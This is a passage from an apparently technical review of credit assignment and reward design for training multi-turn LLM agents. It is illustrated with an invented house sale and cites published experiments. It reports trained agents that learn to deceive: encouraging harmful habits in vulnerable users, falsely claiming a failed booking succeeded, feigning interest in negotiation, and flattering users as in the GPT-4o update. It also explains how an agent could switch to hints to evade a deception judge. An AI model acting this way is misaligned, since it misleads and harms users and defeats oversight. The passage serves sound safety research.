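Methods that restart conversations generate extra data, which would help GRPO too. In the invented house sale, it takes about 200 restarts with each answer to distinguish evading from admitting. A pair of restarts at turn 2 requires generating seven turns (turn 1 once, then turns 2 to 4 twice), so 200 pairs require 1,400 turns. Getting equally good evidence from ordinary conversations takes 500 of them, or 2,000 turns. But the ordinary conversations also provide evidence about the seller's choices at turns 1, 3 and 4, while a method that learns only from the restarted message gets evidence about turn 2 alone.

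*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) controls for extra sampling with a baseline called Budget-Matched GRPO. The paper's method continues rollouts from selected points, and the baseline replaces those continuations with additional ordinary rollouts. If finer credit assignment still performs better, the extra sampling does not explain the gain.

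Both methods should also learn from the same reward. *ProCredit* (2026) applies one progress signal at several levels, so mainly the unit of credit changes. Credit per turn beat the finer credit per token by 8.3 percentage points of task completion with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 3.6 points with a 9-billion-parameter model. If turn rewards change the training goal, both agents need the same final test. *EIBench*, for example, trains agents on changes in a simulated user's emotional state but evaluates them only on the result of the whole dialogue.

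Success rates also vary by chance between training runs. If their standard deviation is 3 points and each method is run three times, the standard error of the difference between the methods' average success rates is $3\sqrt{2/3} \approx 2.4$ points, so a lead of less than about five points could be luck. With 7-billion-parameter models, the leads that Chen and colleagues report for VETTA over the best single-level critic are all under two points.

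*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) makes a more careful comparison, although its results are not specific to dialogue. It trained its own method and GRPO with five seeds each on a matched budget, after trying several learning rates for both. The new method reached 61.7% accuracy at its best checkpoint and 61.4% at the end of training, against 56.2% and 53.8% for GRPO, and every run of the new method beat every run of GRPO. The size of the lead depends on the checkpoint (5.5 points at the best, 7.6 at the end), so both methods need the same rule for choosing one. The main comparison in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is hard to interpret because it sets selected checkpoints of the paper's own method against figures quoted from other papers.

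Zhang checked how 42 papers on credit assignment reported their experiments.

| Reported in the paper | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that scores whole rollouts | 40 |
| Experiment isolating the credit-assignment component | 39 |
| Fully equal models, data and budgets | 19 (another 21 partly) |
| Extra cost of credit assignment, as a direct figure | 21 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
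| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Seven more papers repeated only the evaluation. Zhang warns that the 42 papers are not a random sample and that a missing figure doesn't mean a method fails. Fifteen of the papers concern single-answer reasoning rather than agents. Still, because only 19 fully matched the budgets and only ten repeated the training, many of the reported gains are hard to attribute to better credit assignment.

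### GiGPO in other hands

A team has an interest in seeing its own method win, so tests by other teams that use the method as a baseline are useful. Three such teams have compared GRPO with GiGPO, which adds credit from comparisons between rollouts that passed through the same state.

Fang and colleagues come closest to a replication. They trained both methods with identical settings and three seeds on household chores (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). GiGPO led by 7.6 to 14.9 points. Its lead was 9.1 to 13.3 points in the original GiGPO paper's figures, which Chen and colleagues quote.

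The third comparison is from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The agents cross a grid without falling into holes (FrozenLake), call software functions (BFCL), query a database (InterCode-SQL), or write a program and revise it after seeing which tests it fails (DeepCoder-MT).

| Task and model size | GiGPO's lead over GRPO, in points | Tested by |
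|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B and 7B | +14.9 and +9.7 | Fang and colleagues |
| WebShop, 1.5B and 7B | +10.1 and +7.6 | Fang and colleagues |
| ScienceWorld, 7B | +2.1 | Chen and colleagues |
| Sokoban with sparse rewards, 3B | +35.2 | Chen and colleagues |
| Sokoban with dense rewards, 3B | −13.3 | Chen and colleagues |
| FrozenLake, 4B and 8B | +4.1 and −6.5 | Zhu and colleagues |
| BFCL, 4B and 8B | +1.1 and −1.5 | Zhu and colleagues |
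| DeepCoder-MT, 4B and 8B | −0.2 and −7.8 | Zhu and colleagues |
| InterCode-SQL, 4B and 8B | −1.0 and −3.8 | Zhu and colleagues |

GiGPO's advantage is consistent on the two tasks where its inventors reported it, but unreliable elsewhere. The Sokoban results suggest one reason. When the reward also reflected progress along the way, GRPO's success rate rose from 28.7% to 60.9%, which left less for finer credit assignment to add. That doesn't explain why GiGPO's success rate fell from 63.8% to 47.7%. Some of these differences may be chance, because Chen and colleagues' error margins don't account for variation between training runs, and Zhu and colleagues' results table has none.

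### Better at recovering than at choosing

Zhu and colleagues mainly studied what multi-turn training improves. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mostly using GRPO, then limited how many turns the agents had. The figures below give the share of tasks that the 8-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Task (full turn limit) | Untrained, quarter of the turns | GRPO, quarter of the turns | Untrained, all turns | GRPO, all turns |
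|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| BFCL (24) | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The trained agent did clearly better than its untrained version on every task when it had all its turns, but worse on every task when it had only a quarter of them. The smaller model showed the same pattern, except that it tied with its untrained version on InterCode-SQL under the tight limit. The tight limit didn't cause the worse results by making the tasks impossible. In DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL, every turn is a complete submission, so an agent could in principle succeed on the first.

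However, the measure may exaggerate the reversal. A model with a 5% chance on every task solves 34% of them at least once in eight attempts, the same as a model that always solves 34% and never solves the rest. A customer gives an agent only one attempt, and the second model succeeds far more often on a single attempt. Zhu and colleagues don't include single-attempt results in their comparison by number of turns.

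They also compared the average quality of individual steps, using situations collected equally from trained and untrained 4-billion-parameter agents and sampling 16 next steps from each agent in every situation. The trained agent did better in only 46.8% of situations in DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% in FrozenLake. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole rollouts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

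Both models then faced situations that followed a mistake. In FrozenLake, a random move had taken the agent further from the goal, and in DeepCoder-MT, a small model had damaged the program. Now the trained model chose the better step in 65.7% of FrozenLake situations and 67.3% of DeepCoder-MT ones. It also went on to succeed more often than the untrained model. In FrozenLake it succeeded in 51.3% of cases against 38.6%, and in DeepCoder-MT in 38.5% against 22.9%. On BFCL, where the mistakes were the agents' own failed function calls, the trained model corrected 41.4% of them with its next call and the untrained model 27.2%.

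So the training improved recovery more than it improved ordinary choices. But a low step score doesn't prove that GRPO assigned credit wrongly. In FrozenLake, a step's score is its value if the agent plays perfectly afterwards, and in DeepCoder-MT it is the share of tests that the submitted program passes. A rough program can score low and still be a sensible first submission if the agent uses the test results well.

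On a set of command-line tasks, the untrained model assigned the trained model's individual actions about the same probability as its own. But the trained model assigned its own successful rollouts, taken as whole sequences, a far higher probability than the untrained model did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training teaches the agent to string together steps it could already take.

### Fewer turns instead of finer credit

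More precise step scores helped in FrozenLake, where a program can calculate the exact value of every move. Training on those values, or with GiGPO, made the agent's results vary less across turn limits. When limited to a quarter of the turns, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 38.4% of tasks after training with GiGPO, 28.7% after GRPO and 30.3% without training.

On BFCL, which has no exact step score, GiGPO and PPO barely improved on GRPO under tight limits. With a quarter of the turns, the smaller model reached 3.4% with GiGPO, 4.2% with PPO and 2.5% with GRPO. Zhu and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge of single steps, but even this strong model didn't give consistently useful scores across tasks.

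Their own remedy, BudgetMix, varies the turn limit without changing the reward or the credit method. For each training task, it picks a limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full limit. The prompt includes the number of turns remaining, and an agent that runs out of turns gets zero reward.

This can work when finer credit assignment can't, as an invented variation on the house sale shows. Suppose an honest answer at turn 2 leads to a viewing 60% of the time, and an evasion does equally well if the seller can correct it at turn 3. When every buyer stays for four turns, even perfect credit assignment gives the two answers the same advantage. If half the buyers leave after turn 2, and an evasion never wins a viewing from those who leave, its chance of a viewing falls to 30%. The honest answer then has the higher advantage, provided it still leads to a viewing 60% of the time.

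BudgetMix raised success by an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half, 4.0 with three quarters and 1.3 with all of them. These averages cover GRPO, GiGPO and PPO, both model sizes and all four tasks. The quality of single steps stayed stable or improved slightly during training. BudgetMix also doesn't need longer rollouts, since the turn limits average about 55% of the full number of turns.

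In the same results, changing the turn limit raised success more than changing the credit method. Averaged over all tasks and limits, adding BudgetMix to GRPO raised success by 4.8 points for the smaller model and 5.1 for the larger. Replacing GRPO with PPO added less than one point for either model, while replacing it with GiGPO raised the smaller model's success by 1.4 points and lowered the larger model's by 3.5. The comparison is rough, and the average favours BudgetMix because three of the four test limits were tight and only BudgetMix trained models for them.

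### When the extra precision pays

Finer credit assignment should help more on longer tasks, because the noise in a single final score grows with the number of turns. Zhang conjectures that extra rollouts are the better choice for short tasks and more precise credit for long ones. Zhu and colleagues' results with PPO, whose critic estimates value during the rollout, fit this conjecture. With all turns available, PPO beat GRPO by 7 to 8 points on FrozenLake (up to 70 turns) and by about 3 on BFCL (up to 24), but lost by 2 to 5 points on the two tasks with a limit of ten. The order is the same for both model sizes, but the evidence is weak because there are only four tasks and they differ in much besides length. A task-oriented phone call of six or seven turns would count as a short task.

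When all rollouts in a group succeed or all fail, whether finer credit helps depends on the method. Zhao and colleagues note that GRPO's outcome advantage is zero in these cases. If all rollouts fail with a reward of zero, GiGPO gives no signal either, because the return from every shared state is also zero. A critic trained on other conversations can still assign blame to the turn where the predicted value dropped. Larger groups are a simpler remedy. At a 90% success rate, 66% of groups of four have identical scores, compared with 19% of groups of sixteen, but each larger group takes four times the compute.

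Turn scores also have to be reliable. Suppose a judge model labels turns good or bad and gets a random quarter of them wrong. The wrong labels cancel part of the correct ones and halve the average signal, so learning equally well takes about four times as much data. If the judge instead makes consistent errors, such as favoring the seller's confident lie, training on more data only reinforces the behavior it wrongly favors.

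GiGPO needs states that recur. It improved the choice of single steps in FrozenLake, where agents often stand on the same square, but not consistently in DeepCoder-MT, where two agents rarely write the same program. *RTPO* (2026) argues that rollouts from the same start may have reached such different situations by a given turn that their final scores can't fairly measure what the agent did there. Most of these differences average out over many groups, as they do with equal credit in general. *MICA* (2026), a method for emotional-support dialogue, avoids matched states because the computation they require grows exponentially, which also limits MT-GRPO. It instead combines each turn's immediate reward with the return from that turn onward.

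### What this leaves open for conversation

The few comparisons on dialogue have had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues compared their method, which assigns credit from users' reactions, with outcome-only GRPO, using the same simulated user, prompts and training settings for both. Their method helped mainly on telecom tasks. *UserRL* (2025) trained agents with simulated users in eight environments and found that scoring whole conversations was more effective than distinguishing finely between turns. In Wang and colleagues' tutoring experiment, dividing the outcome among turns at random did about as well as giving every turn the full score. None of these studies repeats another group's dialogue experiment.

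Most of the other evidence comes from tools, code and games, where an agent can often undo a mistake. In DeepCoder-MT, an agent that makes a bad submission loses one turn and sees which tests failed. But a buyer who catches the seller lying about the garage may never trust it again. An agent that has become good at recovering from mistakes but no better at choosing its next message could therefore do worse with people than these benchmarks suggest.

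BudgetMix raises a similar problem, because its agents know how many turns they have left, but customers don't say when their patience will run out. A designer could vary simulated users' patience and hide it from the agent, but Zhu and colleagues tested only limits that the agent could see.

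## Optimising the task reward alone

The reward determines what an agent learns, and credit assignment affects how quickly and reliably it learns. The simplest choice is to reward only task performance. Safety then depends on the initial model, the KL penalty, and any filter that removes bad conversations from the training data or blocks bad messages before they reach the user.

### The case for leaving safety out of the reward

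A program can often check a task reward, so the designer knows exactly what the agent is learning to achieve. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), general-purpose models acting as sellers tended to accept low prices early. These sales used up both the product and a buyer who might have paid more for something else. An agent trained only on the seller's surplus learned to find out what buyers would pay and to match products to those who valued them most, although matching was not part of the reward. The skill carried over to other kinds of buyers, market sizes and price ranges.

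Training on a checkable reward can also make an agent harder to manipulate. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a trained buyer against a seller who insulted and threatened it. The buyer scored 0.501, while the most capable reasoning models scored 0.139. It also kept bargaining when the seller begged, which protects it from begging used as a tactic but would be unkind to a seller who was sincere.

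Optimising the task reward alone avoids having to choose a penalty weight. A designer who subtracts a safety penalty from the reward must decide how many viewings to give up to avoid misleading one buyer, and there may be no good basis for that number.

Another argument is that a safety measure kept out of training remains an independent check. Suppose the invented seller misleads buyers about the garage in 20% of conversations, half the time with an outright lie and half the time with a hint such as "parking is never a problem here". A judge model catches 90% of the lies and 10% of the hints, so it flags 10% of all conversations. If training penalises whatever the judge flags, the seller can switch entirely to hints. It would still mislead buyers in 20% of conversations, but the judge would flag only 2%. Without the penalty, the seller gains nothing by avoiding the judge, so a change in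 the share of flagged conversations is better evidence of a change in how often the seller misleads buyers.

This independence is easy to lose. A designer who trains twenty agents and keeps the one with the best safety score is also selecting for deception that the judge misses, though less strongly than if the agents were trained on the score. The check also only detects a problem and doesn't correct it, and neither does the KL penalty.

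### Negotiating for points

In an early test of this design at Facebook AI Research, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017) trained agents to divide a handful of books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side had its own private values for the items, which added up to 10 points. The reward was the agent's own points, or zero if the two sides didn't agree.

A neural network first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One copy then practised against another, fixed copy, and each token it wrote received the credit

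$$\gamma^{T-t}(r - \mu),$$

where $r$ is the final score, $\mu$ the running average of past scores, $T$ the length of the conversation in tokens and $\gamma = 0.95$. Later tokens therefore got more credit, whichever message had won the deal. In a conversation of 50 tokens, the first got about 8% as much as the last. Some agents also planned during the negotiation. They wrote ten possible messages, simulated five endings for each, and sent the one with the best expected score.

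| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agents' scores by 1.7 points against the imitation model they trained with but lowered them by 0.4 against people. The trained agents tended to repeat the same demand, which worked on the imitation model, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

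Lewis and colleagues also found that their agents feigned interest in items that were worth nothing to them. In one negotiation, the agent valued only the two hats, at 5 points each. It asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it conceded the books, which it didn't value, and got both hats. It scored 10 and the person scored 6. The paper describes numerous cases but gives no rate, and this example comes from an agent that also planned, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour came from reinforcement learning. Asking for the books also isn't a false statement, so a judge that only compared the agent's claims with the facts would have found nothing wrong.

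When both partners learned at once, their messages drifted from human language, so Lewis and colleagues kept one partner fixed and made one update on human conversations after every four reinforcement-learning updates. Some drift remained. The trained model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts human messages, rose from 5.47 to 5.86, although this may partly reflect a change in strategy. The version with planning also tended to open with "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating.

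Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, measured honesty before and after training. Their agents haggled over groceries, and the seller's reward for a deal at price $p$ was its share of the available gain,

$$\frac{p - v_S}{v_B - v_S},$$

where $v_S$ is the lowest price the seller can accept and $v_B$ the highest the buyer can pay. GPT-5.2, which wasn't involved in training, rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest). Training lowered the seller's honesty by up to 0.72 points and the buyer's by 0.35, despite a small KL penalty. In one version the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading.

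Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that profit and deception go together. Training increased both in their experiments, but that doesn't show that the deception earned the profit. Before training, agents who knew both sides' limits misled their partners and still got the worse deal. After joint training, the messages could stay bland while the price offers became much more aggressive, so the agents may have earned most of their extra profit by bargaining harder.

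### Training on users' approval

A chatbot's task reward may be the user's approval, such as a thumbs-up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studies training on this reward, using simulated users in four environments.

| Environment | Situation | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk (1 turn) | The user wants approval for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
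| Booking assistance (2 turns) | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Action advice (2 turns) | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To nudge the user into trying it |
| Political questions (1 turn) | The user expresses a political view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct behaved well in nearly all cases, although it often agreed with users' politics. In each round, a simulated user rated the model's messages from 1 to 10. KTO then used messages from the top sixteenth of conversations as desirable examples and those from the bottom sixteenth as undesirable ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

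These conversations are very short. In exploratory runs with up to ten turns, training was unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm. The experiments therefore provide a lot of evidence about rewarding approval but little about manipulation that builds up over a long conversation.

In the therapy environment, Williams and colleagues also varied how many users were vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the agent learned to encourage harmful habits in them and behaved properly with the rest. It could recognise vulnerable users from background notes that, for example, described them as gullible.

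In the invented house sale, the seller can learn to lie to a small minority of buyers if it can identify them. Suppose that a lie raises the chance of a viewing by 0.3 with trusting buyers and lowers it by 0.1 with everyone else, and that 2% of buyers are trusting. If the seller can't tell them apart, the average effect of lying is $0.02 \times 0.3 - 0.98 \times 0.1 = -0.092$, so it learns to be honest. Lying would pay only if more than a quarter of buyers were trusting. If the seller can tell them apart, it learns to lie to the trusting buyers and be honest with the rest. When fewer buyers are trusting, the seller just needs more conversations to learn the difference.

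The agent also learned to identify vulnerable users from an arbitrary cue. Half the users were vulnerable, and the only clue was that they liked red while the others liked blue. When both groups opened with identical messages, the agent had to rely on what they wrote next and made more mistakes. In that setting, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

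### Adding safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that left the users' ratings unchanged. One mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy environment, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

The other remedy was a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, that removed conversations it classified as harmful before each update. Different versions of the judge used a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point harm scale. Another variant used the rejected messages as undesirable examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every environment. In the booking environment, the judge could see the failed booking and had instructions to treat hiding an error as deception. Filtering there stopped the agent from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded,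 but the agent learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

In the booking and advice environments, filtering failed because the judge missed subtle nudges, which stayed in the training data. In the therapy and political environments, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the agent still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. A filter can therefore be fairly accurate about individual conversations and still not prevent the agent from learning harmful behaviour from the rest.

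With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained agents also did surprisingly well on standard tests, scoring no worse than the original model on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations remained. This supports keeping the test separate from training, and it also shows that a separate test has to include the kinds of users and conversations in which the agent misbehaves.

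### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's existing rewards, which included ones for correctness and safety. Adding a reward to a weighted sum reduces the relative influence of the others, even if their weights stay the same. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI's early assessment is that all these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

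OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. The update did well on its automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and liked it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, the kind of signal the update had added to training, so the trial was poorly suited to reveal that users were rewarding flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

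In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI describes training that rates individual responses, so the case doesn't show what happens when the reward covers a whole conversation. A rating at the end of a conversation might reflect short-term reactions less, but a user who leaves happy may still have received bad advice.

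### Competing for buyers, voters and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. In each task, the model writes one message, and twenty simulated people choose between it and a competing one. The experiment is relevant to the choice of reward, but because each task has only one turn, it does not test credit assignment between turns.

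The basic method trains the model to imitate whichever message the audience preferred. The method in the table below also trains it to predict the audience's comments. "Gain" is the trained model's win rate against the original model minus 50%, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of messages that a judge model flagged for misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain | Flagged before and after training |
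|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen3-8B | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama-3.1-8B | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen3-8B | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama-3.1-8B | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen3-8B | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama-3.1-8B | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The flagged share rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to remain truthful. Most of the increases were small. The 14% increase in deceptive marketing reported in the abstract, for example, amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. The 6.3% gain in sales reported alongside it came from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The strongest result is Qwen's on social media, where disinformation nearly tripled. Llama's disinformation fell by 29% on the same task while its engagement improved.

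People preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the sales gains weren't only an artefact of the simulated audience.

### Where the dishonesty comes from

An agent may be dishonest after training because the task reward favours dishonesty, because the person or model giving the reward can't detect it, or because the starting model was already dishonest. The agent's dishonesty alone therefore doesn't show that the reward taught it to be dishonest. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) draws similar distinctions between misspecified rewards, gaps in supervision and imitation of the training data. These causes can occur together, but they need different remedies.

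In Williams and colleagues' therapy environment, the task reward clearly rewarded harmful behaviour. The starting model mostly behaved well, but vulnerable users gave it higher ratings when it encouraged their harmful habits. These users could already read everything it wrote, so showing them more of the agent's work wouldn't change their ratings, and the designer has to change what earns the reward.

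In the booking environment, users approved because they couldn't see the error, so it could help to wait until they find out before giving the reward. The same change can make a pure task reward favour honesty in the invented house sale, if the reward is 1 for a completed sale instead of a viewing and buyers who come expecting a garage are rarely interested once they see there is none.

| Answer about the garage (invented) | Chance of a viewing | Chance of a sale after a viewing | Chance of a sale | Advantage |
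|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.096 |
| Evades | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.016 |
| Admits there is none | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.064 |

The lie had the highest advantage when the reward was a viewing, but it has the lowest under the new reward, even without a safety term. However, changing the reward discourages only lies that the buyer discovers before the reward arrives. The buyer might not discover a lie about the roof until the first winter, which would be too late to affect the reward.

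A designer has to test the starting model before training to find out what it contributed. The five untrained models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty when they alone knew both sides' price limits, on a scale where 2 means withholding information without lying. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents had deception rates above 0.84 before any further training and without permission to deceive. Explicit permission made GPT-5's bids more deceptive but didn't help it win. If a model starts out this deceptive, reinforcement learning has many deceptive messages to reinforce if they raise the task reward, and the model may keep producing them even if they don't.

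The result for Qwen's sales pitches is harder to explain. With the basic training method, misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while sales rose by only 0.08 points. If the false claims were winning customers, sales should have improved more. The model may have learned a more promotional style from the pitches it imitated.

### Selling more without lying more

Training agents for a business outcome doesn't always make them less truthful. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) trained agents to phone potential car buyers and persuade them to accept a follow-up contact on the messaging app WeChat. The outcome made up 80% of the reward, and scores for individual turns made up the rest. In the tests, GPT-5.5 played the customer and also checked the agent's claims against the information the agent had been given. An agent succeeded with a simulated customer if at least one of three calls led to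 a contact.

| Agent | Success | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, imitation only | 4.8% | 10.3% |
| 4B, trained against a fixed 4B customer | 37.2% | 9.7% |
| 4B, trained against DeepSeek V4 Pro as customer | 22.4% | 25.5% |
| 4B, trained together with its customer | 53.4% | 28.6% |
| 9B, imitation only | 62.8% | 2.5% |
| 9B, trained against a fixed 9B customer | 78.8% | 13.5% |
| 9B, trained against DeepSeek V4 Pro as customer | 84.6% | 9.9% |
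| 9B, trained together with its customer | 89.6% | 8.5% |
| GLM-5.2, instructions only | 85.4% | 3.8% |

Training made one small agent nearly eight times as successful without making it hallucinate more, but the other trained agents in the table hallucinated more than their imitation-only versions. Among the trained 9-billion-parameter agents, however, the more successful ones had lower hallucination rates, and GLM-5.2 sold almost as well as the best of them with less than half as many unsupported claims. So these results don't suggest that an agent has to make things up to sell.

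The hallucination rate counts lies as well as mistakes that bring the agent no benefit. It rises both when an agent invents a discount to win over a customer and when an agent misremembers the customer's preferred model, but only the invented discount is likely to earn a higher task reward.

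## Subtracting a penalty for a safety measure

A designer who doesn't want to rely on the starting model for honesty can put a safety measure into the reward:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{task}} - w\,C,$$

where $C$ is the safety measure, with higher values for worse behaviour, and $w$ is the penalty weight. At $w = 0$ only the task counts. At the other extreme, the designer drops the task reward and trains the agent only to keep $C$ low. Anyone who chooses a design in between has to decide what $C$ counts and how large $w$ should be. The right $w$ depends on $C$, because the same weight can be negligible for one measure and overwhelming for another.

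In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested both extremes and a mixture. In their main task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. Five facts matter: whether the house is big, is in a quiet neighbourhood, and has a garage, a basement and a backyard.

### Measuring how far the agent misled its listener

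Simple measures of deception score the agent's messages one by one. A judge model can count how many are deceptive, rate each from 1 to 5, or count how many contain false information. All three can miss an agent that misleads without lying. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples, a customer wants a light laptop with a touchscreen. The support agent talks about a "vibrant, responsive panel" and says the laptop fits easily into a backpack. The judge found no deceptive messages, even though the customer ends up believing that the laptop has a touchscreen, a low weight and a long battery life, none of which it has.

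Belief misalignment measures the effect on the listener instead:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big).$$

Here $\phi$ lists the facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The listener's beliefs are $b_0$ before the agent's first message and $b_n$ after its $n$th and last. A language model estimates these beliefs from the dialogue. The double bars denote the listener's total error over all the facts. The score is positive if the listener ended further from the truth than they began, and negative if they ended closer.

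Twenty people rated 60 dialogues for deception, 15 from each of four tasks. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, while the three measures based on single messages correlated at between 0.584 and 0.672. A fifth measure, deceptive regret, which adds up how far the listener's beliefs move in either direction, correlated at 0.738. With 60 dialogues, the 95% confidence interval around 0.788 runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so the lead over deceptive regret could easily be chance. But deceptive regret is clearly flawed, because it gives a high score to an honest seller who corrects a buyer's false beliefs.

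### Choosing a weight for the house sale

In the invented house sale, the buyer starts out 50% confident about each of three facts, so the total error is 1.5. The seller's truthful description of the size at turn 1 lowers this error by 0.4. At turn 2, a lie about the garage raises it by 0.4, an evasion leaves it unchanged, and an admission lowers it by another 0.4. Averaged over the four turns, belief misalignment is 0 for the seller who lies, −0.1 for the seller who evades and −0.2 for the seller who admits the truth.

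A designer who doesn't want to reward the seller for being informative might count only increases in error. The lie then gets a penalty of $0.4/4 = 0.1$, and the other two answers get no penalty.

| Answer about the garage (invented) | Chance of a viewing | Signed measure | Total reward, $w = 2$ | Increases only | Total reward, $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
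| Evades | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Admits there is none | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the signed measure, the admission earns $0.5 + 0.2w$ and the lie earns 0.8, so the admission is the best answer once the weight exceeds 1.5. Evasion is never the best answer. With the one-sided measure, the lie earns $0.8 - 0.1w$, and evasion earns more than the lie once the weight exceeds 2. The admission is never the best answer under this measure, because neither it nor the evasion is penalized and the evasion brings more viewings.

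Training with the two measures therefore produces different sellers. The signed measure rewards the seller for informing the buyer, while the one-sided measure only discourages misinforming them. The difference is larger if the buyer arrives 90% sure that there is a garage. Saying nothing leaves that false belief in place, and neither measure penalizes it. But correcting the buyer would lower the signed score by $0.8/4 = 0.2$, so a seller who stays silent gives up a reward under the signed measure and nothing under the one-sided measure.

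The choice between the signed and one-sided measures matters more when the seller is trained on the penalty alone. With the signed measure, the seller should learn to tell the buyer every fact as early as possible, while with the one-sided measure it can get a perfect score by never saying anything about the house.

Going above the break-even weight doesn't eliminate lying if training also includes a KL penalty. With the signed measure and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy still lies 12% of the time at $w = 2$ and 2% at $w = 3$.

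### Offsetting and diluting a lie

The signed measure gives the lying seller a score of 0, the same as a seller who says nothing, because the truth about the size cancels the lie about the garage. Anyone who looks only at the total would conclude that the buyer was not harmed.

This offsetting doesn't weaken the incentive not to lie in a plain weighted sum. Whatever the seller said at turn 1, lying at turn 2 still adds $0.1w$ more to the weighted penalty than evading and $0.2w$ more than admitting. But offsetting matters when a designer uses the total to sort conversations into good and bad ones, as KTO requires, or sets a limit on the total. In both cases, a seller can make up for a profitable lie by adding harmless truths.

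The total also splits exactly into changes from one turn to the next. If $E_t$ is the buyer's total error after turn $t$,

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(E_t - E_{t-1}\big),$$

because the errors in between cancel. For the lying seller, the errors are 1.5, 1.1, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, and the changes are −0.4, +0.4, 0 and 0. A designer can therefore charge the lie at turn 2 without changing the total for the conversation. This resembles potential-based shaping, but the error doesn't drop to zero when the conversation ends, so the penalty changes which policy is best, as the designer intends.

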